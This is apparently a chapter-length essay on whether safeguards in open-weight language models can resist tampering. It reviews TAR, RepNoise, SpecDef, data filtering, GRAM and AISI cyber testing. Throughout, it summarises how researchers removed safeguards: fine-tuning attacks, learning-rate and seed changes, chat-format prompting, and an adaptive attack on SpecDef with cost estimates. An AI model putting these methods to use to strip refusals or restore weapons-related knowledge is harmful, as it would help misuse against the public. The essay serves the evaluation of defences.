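The researchers tested TAR on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons but are not dangerous themselves. Guessing scores 25 per cent. On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5 per cent. After fine-tuning attacks, models protected by four other methods averaged between 57 and 66 per cent, while the TAR model averaged 31 to 35 per cent, depending on the version of the paper.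 Its accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by about 11 points on average across the three fields. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, 64 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model still succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

In August 2024, safeguards trained to resist fine-tuning looked like a breakthrough. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards built with their method, TAR, "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and they tested it against up to 28 attacks. They acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning worked better against TAR than others, but expected later work to fix this easily.

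### Running the same attacks again

Four months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and a similar method, RepNoise, which is meant to turn a model's internal representations of harmful material into random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

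Qi and colleagues reran the RepNoise tests with the original model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples, which the original code always presented in the same order. They ran each attack five times. In two of the settings, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. The original result was within the range of the new ones, so the developers had reported it correctly but had been lucky with the order of the examples.

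TAR had the same problem. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported scores near 25 per cent for two of their attacks and about 45 per cent for a third. Over five runs with different random choices, the best score for each attack exceeded 60 per cent, close to the model's score before unlearning. An attacker can keep the best result, so an attack that works 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding within five attempts.

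Averages across different attacks can mislead in the same way. Of the 28 attacks on TAR in biology, 20 were variations on one kind of fine-tuning with the same data, and only two used a common, cheaper kind that largely broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25 per cent and two restore it to 70, the average is 28 per cent. That looks like near-perfect protection, but an attacker who knows about either of the two can still restore the model to 70 per cent.

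Qi and colleagues also found that when TAR worked, its protection seemed to depend on training becoming unstable in the first few steps, even though Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their $L_{TR}$ specifically to avoid a defence that held only at the start. An ordinary change to the training settings avoided the instability and recovered most of the knowledge every time.

### Knowledge that was still there

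If a model has lost its knowledge of a subject, training it on something else should not bring that knowledge back. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on material that the method was not meant to affect, and its score on weapons-related biology questions largely recovered. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Both methods had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it. Bengio and colleagues cite several other studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

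The safeguards in the first public TAR model could be bypassed without fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues put the same biology questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the model's full answers, its score rose from about 25 per cent to more than 45 per cent. Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found a mistake in their training data and released a second version, which did not have this weakness. But the second version often answered innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. It scored 4.8 per cent on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4 per cent for the original Llama. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects, 32 per cent on one test, up from 22 per cent.

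These results weaken any guarantee based on inability. A developer might sincerely report that a model has lost a capability, with test scores to support the claim, when the capability is still there and just no longer appears in tests. Such a model belongs in the "unwilling" category.

Qi and colleagues think the research has some value, but they want developers to make narrower claims. They use the rating system for safes as an example to follow. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. This is a good guarantee because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time. A similar rating would be less useful for a model, though. A guard may interrupt a burglar who needs 15 minutes, but someone who has downloaded a model can work on it undisturbed for as long as they like.

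### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tests comparable in *TAMPERBENCH*. Casper and colleagues had observed that developers of defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. Hossain and colleagues applied the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama that other researchers had already hardened against attack, including a TAR model.

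The tampering ranged from harmless fine-tuning, which sometimes weakens refusals by accident, to deliberate training on harmful examples. One kind altered the model's internal activity while it was running, without changing the weights. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

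Hossain and colleagues excluded any tampered model that lost more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies with requests but has lost much of its knowledge is of little use to an attacker. Without this rule, the search lowered one Qwen model's score on the test from 59 per cent to 18 per cent.

For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion weights all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered Llama's worst result by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45 per cent to 18 before any attack. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The researchers applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none of the resulting 21 models withstood the full set of attacks while staying useful. In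 a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as their smaller counterparts.

Defences worked better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps, made only 2 per cent of its training examples harmful, and tuned two defences against it. One of them, Booster, reduced the harmfulness of a Qwen model after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On one of the Llama models, Booster only brought harmfulness down to 0.41, and both defences failed on every model against the full-strength attack. But a careless company might use a training set much like this one, with a few harmful examples in it, so even this limited protection could be useful.

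The benchmark covers only refusal-based safeguards, and the judge does not check whether a convincing answer would work. Other groups are extending such tests. *TamperTest*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, measures safety throughout a fine-tuning run instead of only before and after. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts and internal activity with far fewer resources.

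### Why curvature slows training

The defences so far came with test results but no proof. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of how fast anyone can retrain a model. Domenic Rosati also led the earlier work on RepNoise.

Training is meant to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is a possible set of weights. At each step, the software moves the weights a little way in the direction of steepest descent, and the learning rate determines how far. The landscape has high curvature where its slope changes quickly, and a long step there can overshoot the bottom of a valley and end up higher on the other side. The constant $L$ is the most that the slope can change per unit of distance. A safe learning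 rate is $1/L$, which makes the steps shorter when the curvature is higher.

A valley with just two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why this slows training. Let the loss be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(L a^2 + b^2\right)$$

so that the valley is steep in one direction and gentle in the other. With a learning rate of $1/L$, one step takes $a$ to the bottom, but each step reduces $b$ by only a fraction $1/L$ of its value. If $L$ is 100, $b$ shrinks by 1 per cent a step and needs about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of where it began. If $L$ is a million, it needs about 4.6 million steps. The steep direction forces the software to take tiny steps even though nearly all the remaining distance lies in the gentle one.

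A faster method, devised by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, uses momentum from earlier steps. For a bowl-shaped loss, it is sure to get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value after $k$ steps if

$$k \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} \;-\; 1$$

where $\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Because $L$ is under a square root, making it 10,000 times larger multiplies the number of steps by about 100. A bound of 99 steps, for example, becomes 9,999. For plain descent on a less well-behaved loss, Rosati and colleagues give a worst-case bound that grows with the square of $L$, so the same change would multiply it by 100 million.

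The formula also suggests two other defenses. A defender could move the starting weights further from the attacker's goal, but a trained model is already close to most of what people want to teach it, and earlier attempts to increase the distance worked badly. A defender could also trap the model in a poor local minimum, where training gets stuck, but such traps are rare and hard to find, and adding some randomness to the training can get a model out of them. Rosati and colleagues therefore concentrated on curvature.

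The bounds give the number of steps that is enough in the hardest cases, and a particular run may need fewer. If the valley above had only its steep direction, a single step would reach the bottom however large $L$ was. A high $L$ means that fast training isn't guaranteed, but whether training is slow depends on the rest of the landscape, so the experiments matter as much as the formula.

### SpecDef and the limit on it

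Rosati and colleagues derived a method called SpecDef from this theory. It greatly increases how strongly a few of the model's layers stretch their inputs, then cancels the effect elsewhere in the model. The model's outputs stay almost the same, but the landscape around its weights becomes much more sharply curved. Rosati and colleagues prove that the method can raise this curvature as high as the developer likes. They first used it on a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had already been through unlearning, and the model's scores on general tests changed by no more than about one point. Preparing ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model took less than 15 seconds.

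They then compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences. The table shows the average number of fine-tuning steps the model needed to score above 60 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. The columns are three of the five learning rates they tried.

| Defence | Lowest rate | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | Not within 510 | 30 | 23 |
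| RepNoise | Not within 510 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not within 510 | 66 | 66 |
| SpecDef | Model broke down | Model broke down | Model broke down |

RMU, RepNoise and TAR all appear to work when tested only at the lowest learning rate. At the higher rates, which are quite ordinary, RMU and RepNoise withstood an extra 10 to 23 steps of fine-tuning and TAR about 50. A model trained on filtered data lasted longer, 126 steps at the highest rate, but no earlier defence held at every rate.

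With SpecDef, training damaged the model within about ten steps at every learning rate, leaving its score below chance. The researchers count this as a success because the attacker is left without a useful model. In an image generator that had been trained to unlearn nudity, fine-tuning brought nudity back in 119 of 205 images without further protection, 62 with an earlier defence and none with SpecDef. Three training methods that were more sophisticated also failed to overcome SpecDef when the developer had set it strong enough.

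On the 20-billion-weight model, a weak SpecDef setting made the attack faster. At one learning rate, the score passed 60 per cent after about 16 steps, compared with 580 for the unprotected model. Higher curvature means steeper slopes, which can speed up training until the steps become so large that it breaks down. A developer who used SpecDef carelessly could therefore make a model easier to misuse.

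SpecDef also blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind. People can still run the model, but a hospital can't adapt it to medical notes and a university can't teach it a minority language. Many people download a model's weights mainly to customise it in this way, so SpecDef achieves only half of the original aim. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later methods might block training on some subjects and allow it on others, but nobody has yet shown how.

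All of this assumes that the person doing the fine-tuning isn't trying to defeat the defence. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows how the defence works can restore fast training, with overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. Under fairly standard assumptions, this applies to every defence that works by slowing training, not just SpecDef.

Raising SpecDef's multiplier doesn't stop the attack either. On a small model with 360 million weights, the researchers raised it a hundredfold, from 100,000 to 10 million. The attacker's working copy of the model then had to be about ten times larger than the protected file, instead of four times. Even at the highest setting, the attack needed only 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

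The theorem does not show that tamper resistance is impossible. It would not cover a model that lacked the knowledge, or one that ran only on approved hardware, an alternative that Rosati and colleagues suggest exploring. Work on resisting fine-tuning also continues, for instance in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). But a developer who relies only on slowing an attacker's training can no longer claim that a better version of this defense might eventually stop every attacker.

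### What a developer could honestly promise

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which any harm would be accidental, from a "security regime", in which motivated attackers have varying amounts of skill and money. Developers can be justified in guaranteeing a safeguard in the safety regime but not in the security regime.

In the safety regime, a developer could promise, for example: "If you fine-tune this file with one of these common programs, at its recommended settings, for up to 64 steps, on data with no more than 2 per cent harmful examples, its refusals will survive at least 99 times out of 100." The developer can test such a promise by sampling, because ordinary users aren't searching for the one combination that fails. About 300 independent runs without a failure would support the 99 per cent figure with 95 per cent confidence. Rosati and colleagues used three runs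 per setting. At the same confidence level, three runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent. A guarantee would therefore need far more testing, though runs this short take little compute.

Such a promise would prevent real harm. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning left an unprotected Llama model with an average harmfulness of 0.35, which a defence called CRL reduced to 0.26. CRL did almost nothing against deliberate attacks, but most companies that customise a model are not attacking it. A developer willing to give up customisation altogether could use SpecDef and promise that ordinary fine-tuning will fail before it produces a working model without safeguards.

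In the security regime, the promise has to hold against an attacker who has read the paper describing the defence. The developer could truthfully report that one team with a stated budget failed to remove the safeguard, but a promise that covers every attacker needs a lower limit on the effort required to remove it. The known result for SpecDef is an attack, which instead sets an upper limit on that effort. Tests of the earlier defences already show that a few dozen fine-tuning steps are enough to remove them.

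Developers can promise only that these safeguards will be somewhat inconvenient to remove. That might deter people with little skill or equipment, at least until someone more capable publishes a copy of the model without the safeguard. Rosati and colleagues say it would not stop a state that wanted the model for weapons. Developers have not promised even this much. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, examined eight developers and recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for the open-weight models of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic, the eighth, had released no open weights.

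### Buying time

A safeguard that eventually fails may still be useful if it lasts long enough for other defences to improve. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order could screen customers better, and software companies could fix more security flaws. Stephen Casper argues in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that existing methods could meaningfully reduce the risk. An attacker who has to spend more money and effort on the model also has more chances to make mistakes or give up.

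How much time this buys depends on how quickly the attacker's costs fall. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* works this out for biological risks. If costs fall by a factor of $r$ each year, a safeguard that costs $C$ to remove today stays out of reach of someone with a budget $B$ for

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln r} \text{ years}$$

The essay puts $r$ at 1.4 if only computer hardware improves, and at 4.2 if training methods also keep improving at their recent rate. For a safeguard to keep out someone with 10,000 dollars for three years, removing it would have to cost about 27,000 dollars today in the first case and about 740,000 in the second. The 4.2 estimate may be too pessimistic, because it is based on the falling cost of training a model from scratch, and the cost of fine-tuning an existing model may not fall as fast. But AI agents can increasingly do the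 engineering themselves, which removes much of the need for expertise.

Undoing the best safeguard in the essay would cost about $200 on a model with roughly 7 billion weights. Larger models might cost more to unlock, but the essay reports finding no published measurements of how quickly the cost rises with size. If the cost rises in proportion to size, unlocking a model with 700 billion weights would cost $20,000, still short of both targets. The cost may rise more slowly, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples.

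Any safeguard can also protect a model only until training a similar one from scratch becomes cheaper than removing the safeguard. The essay cites Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences at an estimated cost of $10 million. At the faster rate of decline, training an equivalent model would cost less than $100,000 within about four years. Attackers may not have to wait that long, because if even one developer releases an equally capable model without the safeguard, they can use that model instead.

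A useful delay may still be possible for a very large model whose attackers have small budgets, but it would have to come from something much stronger than the methods that train resistance into a finished model. The 200 dollars paid for 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or about two cents a step, on a model that had learned less about dangerous biology in the first place because its developers had filtered the training data. At that price, the 66 steps that undid TAR would have cost about 1.30 dollars.

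## Models trained without dangerous knowledge

Researchers produced the model that took 10,000 steps to retrain by removing texts about dangerous biology from its data before training began. Refusals and unlearning leave knowledge in the weights, where fine-tuning can bring it back. If a model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it, which means finding suitable texts as well as paying for computing time.

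Filtering also lets the developer offer the training data as evidence, in addition to low test scores, and anyone with access to the data can search it. After unlearning, a developer can show only low test scores, and the first TAR model had low scores while it still had the dangerous knowledge.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They started with 15,231 scientific papers in the collection behind the WMDP test and used a language model to pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. If a training document contained at least two of these terms, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents decided whether to remove it. Nearly 92 per cent of documents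 contained fewer than two and needed only the initial text search, which takes little compute.

The researchers tried two main versions. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist catches, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter is the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 per cent. On a mixed set of labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the relevant ones, but fewer than half of those it caught were relevant, so the strong filter discards a lot of harmless science.

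O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training, even in the version that used the classifier throughout.

The result was hard to measure because a model can score 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions just by choosing the longest answer. The researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without being shown the question. They also built a version in which the model is never shown the four options together. Instead, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and selects the highest.

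| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice (chance is 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, options scored separately (chance is 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Plausible continuations of everyday scenes | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

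When the options are scored separately, the strongly filtered model does no better than guessing. With 1,076 questions, the margin of error is about 2.6 points, so the model could still know about 3 per cent of the answers and guess the rest. But its multiple-choice score is well above chance, perhaps because some exploitable questions remain. Filtering barely lowered the general scores. However, the unfiltered model was weak, so the filter had only a modest amount of dangerous knowledge to keep out.

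### Ten thousand steps, at one setting

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on two passes through 24,453 specialist papers, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity, and with a version of circuit breaking strengthened with simulated attacks. These methods did about as well as filtering before fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long.

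A simpler experiment is better evidence that the knowledge was missing. The researchers fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. A filtered model should therefore still lack the dangerous biology knowledge after someone strips its refusals or adapts it for customer service.

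The 10,000-step figure deserves less trust because all the reported attacks used a single learning rate. The filtered model that Rosati and colleagues attacked at several rates lasted only 126 steps at the highest rate. The 200-dollar estimate for 10,000 steps may also be too high. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such run at about 50 dollars, provided that the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

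O'Brien and colleagues concede that the computing is cheap but argue that the dataset is the main obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars, and the researchers expect that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. Actual dangerous material should be harder to assemble than these stand-ins. Their argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how good the dataset must be for the attack to work. An attacker might also get a stronger model to write some of the data, since the outputs of safeguarded closed models can already make open-weight models more capable of harm.

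### When the prompt contains the answer

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions that an expert could answer from memory and a layperson could answer only with a particular paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking often still failed, so the two methods complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

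O'Brien and colleagues note that a model probably adds little in such cases, because anyone who can give it a search tool can also search for themselves. That holds for an expert, but a novice may find the right paper and not understand it. Filtering removes what a model remembers of the literature, but the model can still read it. The filtered models easily extracted the answer from technical text, and a much more capable filtered model could presumably explain the paper, connect it with others and correct the reader's mistakes.

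### Anthropic's filter and a misleading test

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes similar work at Anthropic to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance, with no significant loss on harmless tasks. The remaining two-thirds would be a serious gap in any safety guarantee, and the study did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the removed knowledge.

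The most useful finding from Chen and colleagues is that a classifier's test score, reported alone, can be misleading evidence that a filter works. They tested classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, slightly ahead of a small specialised classifier. But when they used Claude to double-check the small classifier's decisions on real training data, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones.

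### Small fragments of text

Filters that accept or reject whole documents also miss knowledge mentioned in passing. An article about water-saving farms may mention salmonella, and deleting the article to remove one sentence wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

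They measured success by how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. At the largest model size, it would need about 30 times less to match document filtering and more than 7,000 times less to match token filtering. Both factors grew with model size. Models trained with the best token filter also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model, so filtering out knowledge of a subject doesn't necessarily make it harder to train a model to refuse questions about it.

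The 7,000-fold slowdown overstates the protection against an attacker, because it describes learning medicine from text that contains almost none, and an attacker would use medical text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to a billion weights on similarly filtered data and then fine-tuned them on medical papers. After document filtering, the largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Token filtering raised this to 230,000.

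This is about 3,000 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used, probably mostly because the two studies measured different things. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning enough to answer hard questions. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat any one number as the safeguard's strength.

Glarou and Jaggi also improved on filtering. Every 50 training steps, they trained the model for one step to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The attack on the largest model then took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as with document filtering alone, but still only about 0.01 per cent of the text used to train the model. The method did little damage to general performance, though it made the model somewhat worse at biology.

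### Putting the knowledge in removable parts

If a developer filters virology out of the training data, the resulting model is no help to a vaccine laboratory. The developer could train a second model for the laboratory and a third for a security company, but each would need its own training run. Modular training aims to produce all three in one run by confining each kind of knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete.

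*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio developed. GRAM builds on earlier work, including *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that governments should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models instead of banning open ones, and mentioned GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

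GRAM adds small modules to every layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject, alongside a large core. The output of a layer's core and modules is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The software then always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. Most of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the module. When the text is general, the software occasionally switches on a random module as well, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

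To publish the weights safely, the developer would delete the virology module from the file. Setting $m_i$ to 0 would not be enough, because a downloader could set it back to 1. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users.

Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 800 million weights, using modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They scored each model by how far through training an ordinary model, trained on everything, had reached the same accuracy in predicting text. A score of 1 means the model matched the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matched the ordinary model halfway through training.

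With its modules deleted, GRAM came close to matching models trained separately on filtered data, using a fifth of their total training compute. Its advantage was clearest when only half the training data had subject labels. Filters can't remove unlabelled text, so the filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, while GRAM scored 0.60. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts. Real training data is never perfectly labelled, so this advantage could matter a great deal.

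The test of tamper resistance was mild. The simulated attacker had about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge. They also haven't tested what happens when a developer trains a GRAM model to follow instructions, which could undo some of the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products and is not sure it ever will.

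### Working out what the filter removed

A filter removes texts from the training data, but a capable enough model might infer what they contained. Thinking Machines gives the main reason to think that biology is partly protected from such inference. Much of the subject consists of experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, which a model learns from particular documents. For example, somebody has to measure how long a certain vaccine keeps at room temperature, because it can't be deduced.

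But a model can make a good guess if it knows how long similar vaccines keep. The protein study by Maiwald and colleagues suggests how much a model can infer from related material. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on protein sequences, leaving all known viral proteins out of the data for some of them, and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models trained on everything grew, they got steadily better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models improved about 36 per cent as much (the uncertainty range is 13 to 60 per cent), and they must have learned this from non-viral proteins. The figure can't be applied to language models, but it shows that withheld knowledge can partly return as a model gets better at related subjects.

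None of the language-model experiments properly tested whether a model can infer the knowledge that was filtered out, because none of the models was a strong reasoner. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters and hadn't been trained to follow instructions. A direct test would take a much more capable model trained on filtered data, deny it any search tool, and ask it for experimental results that the remaining texts don't contain. Until someone runs such a test, a developer can't assume that a filter that works on a weak model will work on a strong one. The risk is greater for a model connected to a laboratory, because it could help make the missing measurements.

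### Why cybersecurity is harder

Cybersecurity relies much less on facts that have to be measured. A model can find a security flaw by reading a program closely and noticing what happens when the input is longer than the programmer expected. This takes the same understanding of code that makes the model useful to programmers. A developer could remove descriptions of known attacks, but a good programmer could reinvent many of them, and removing the model's programming skill would destroy much of its value as a product.

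An attacker can also restore missing hacking skills without a specialist dataset. A computer can check whether an attack on a practice system worked, so the attacker can let the model try repeatedly and reinforce its successes. This training added little to gpt-oss, but a more capable model would succeed more often and so have more to learn from. The method would be slower in biology, where each check may take weeks in a laboratory.

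GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted more such papers. A model could do badly on that test and still be good at breaking into computers, so the results are inconclusive. The researchers acknowledge that no method may be able to separate a dangerous ability from a useful one if the two overlap too much.

Filtering also works badly against tendencies such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained without harmful and toxic text, and found that these models were not consistently better than unfiltered ones at resisting fine-tuning. A model can form an insult from ordinary words, whereas the details of a laboratory method appear in only a few documents. Specialised biology is therefore the best candidate for removal, and offensive cybersecurity is a poor one.

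### What slips through

Even in biology, a few missed documents may be enough to teach a model dangerous knowledge. A filter that catches 98 per cent of the relevant texts lets through 200 out of every 10,000. The 98 per cent figure is probably optimistic for the open web, because only about a tenth of the relevant documents in O'Brien and colleagues' test of their blocklist came from there. Most were scientific papers, or versions of them that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures or exams. Their main training data was also in English, so the result is weak evidence about dangerous texts in other languages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned basic French from short quotations in those documents. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so a filter may have to become stricter as models grow. A developer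 can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious, but this also removes more harmless science.

Outsiders can best check an open-source developer's filter if they can see the training data, but an attacker who has both the original collection and the filtered one can find the dangerous documents by comparing them. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their dataset of filtered text as a precaution. A trusted outside inspector could search the data without publishing it, though everyone else would have to trust the inspector's findings.

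### From small models to the frontier

The trends in these studies mostly look encouraging. In medicine, virology and viral proteins, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as both grew. However, Roland and colleagues caution that their larger models were still better at the filtered-out subjects than their smaller ones.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a developer trains a model with $10^{26}$ operations, the original threshold in SB 1047, and that token filtering causes the same 7,000-fold slowdown as in Rathi and Radford's largest model. The filtered model would then know about as much of the forbidden subject as an unfiltered model trained with

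$$\frac{10^{26}}{7{,}000} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

That is about half the compute used to train the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, which did poorly on the biology questions. With document filtering and its 30-fold slowdown, the figure is $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, about a hundred times that model's compute. If the numbers carried over, a frontier model would have little of the forbidden knowledge after token filtering but could have a good deal after document filtering. The slowdown might well be larger at frontier scale, but nobody has measured it there or for weapons-related biology.

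The cost of restoring filtered knowledge by retraining rises with model size, but too slowly to be reassuring. Glarou and Jaggi found that undoing document filtering took about 100,000 tokens whether the model had 100 million weights or 1 billion, so the cost rose only because each token costs more to process in a larger model. If the same held for the $50 attack on the *Deep Ignorance* model, it would cost about $7,000 on a model with a trillion weights. Among the protein models, larger ones did need more retraining data, but restoring the largest still cost only $47 to $79. The removed sequences came from a public database, so developers of biological models who rely on filtering, such as those of Evo 2, can't count on the data being scarce.

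### The strongest promise these models support

The developers of the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model could promise that it does no better than guessing on a published set of biology questions when the answer options are scored separately, and that fine-tuning it on ordinary text will not change this. The promise would cover modified copies, including those that no longer refuse requests. No developer could honestly promise as much about safeguards added after training. The promise would still hold against someone who wants the knowledge but has no specialist texts or other model to supply it.

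The promise can't cover an attacker who has a good collection of specialist papers or who puts the missing information into the prompt. It also concerns only factual questions, and a model that fails all of them could still help with another part of an attack. For a frontier model, a developer would have to repeat the tests and add one for whether the model can rederive the missing information. Even then, the promise would reduce the danger only while no equally capable unfiltered model was available to download.

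The promise about ordinary fine-tuning also needs more trials. O'Brien and colleagues ran four, all on the same Wikipedia text. A promise that holds 99 times out of 100 needs about 300. At $50 a run, 300 runs on varied data would cost $15,000, compared with the $476,000 computing contract that covered the project's training runs.

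## What observation of released models shows

Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can test the same file that attackers download, and investigators can look for harm that people have done with it. This evidence comes too late to stop the release, but it can prove a developer's claims wrong. In 2026, outside testers published extensively on what open-weight models can do in cybersecurity. There is much less evidence of what people have done with them, but both sides of the argument have drawn strong conclusions from it.

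### How far behind the open models are

The estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Testers matched each open model with a closed model that had done about as well, then counted the months between the two releases (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those needing some technical background to those needing more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from February.

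The testers also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this network as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Both ends of the range therefore come from GLM-5.2's results, on different tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not led the field in cybersecurity.

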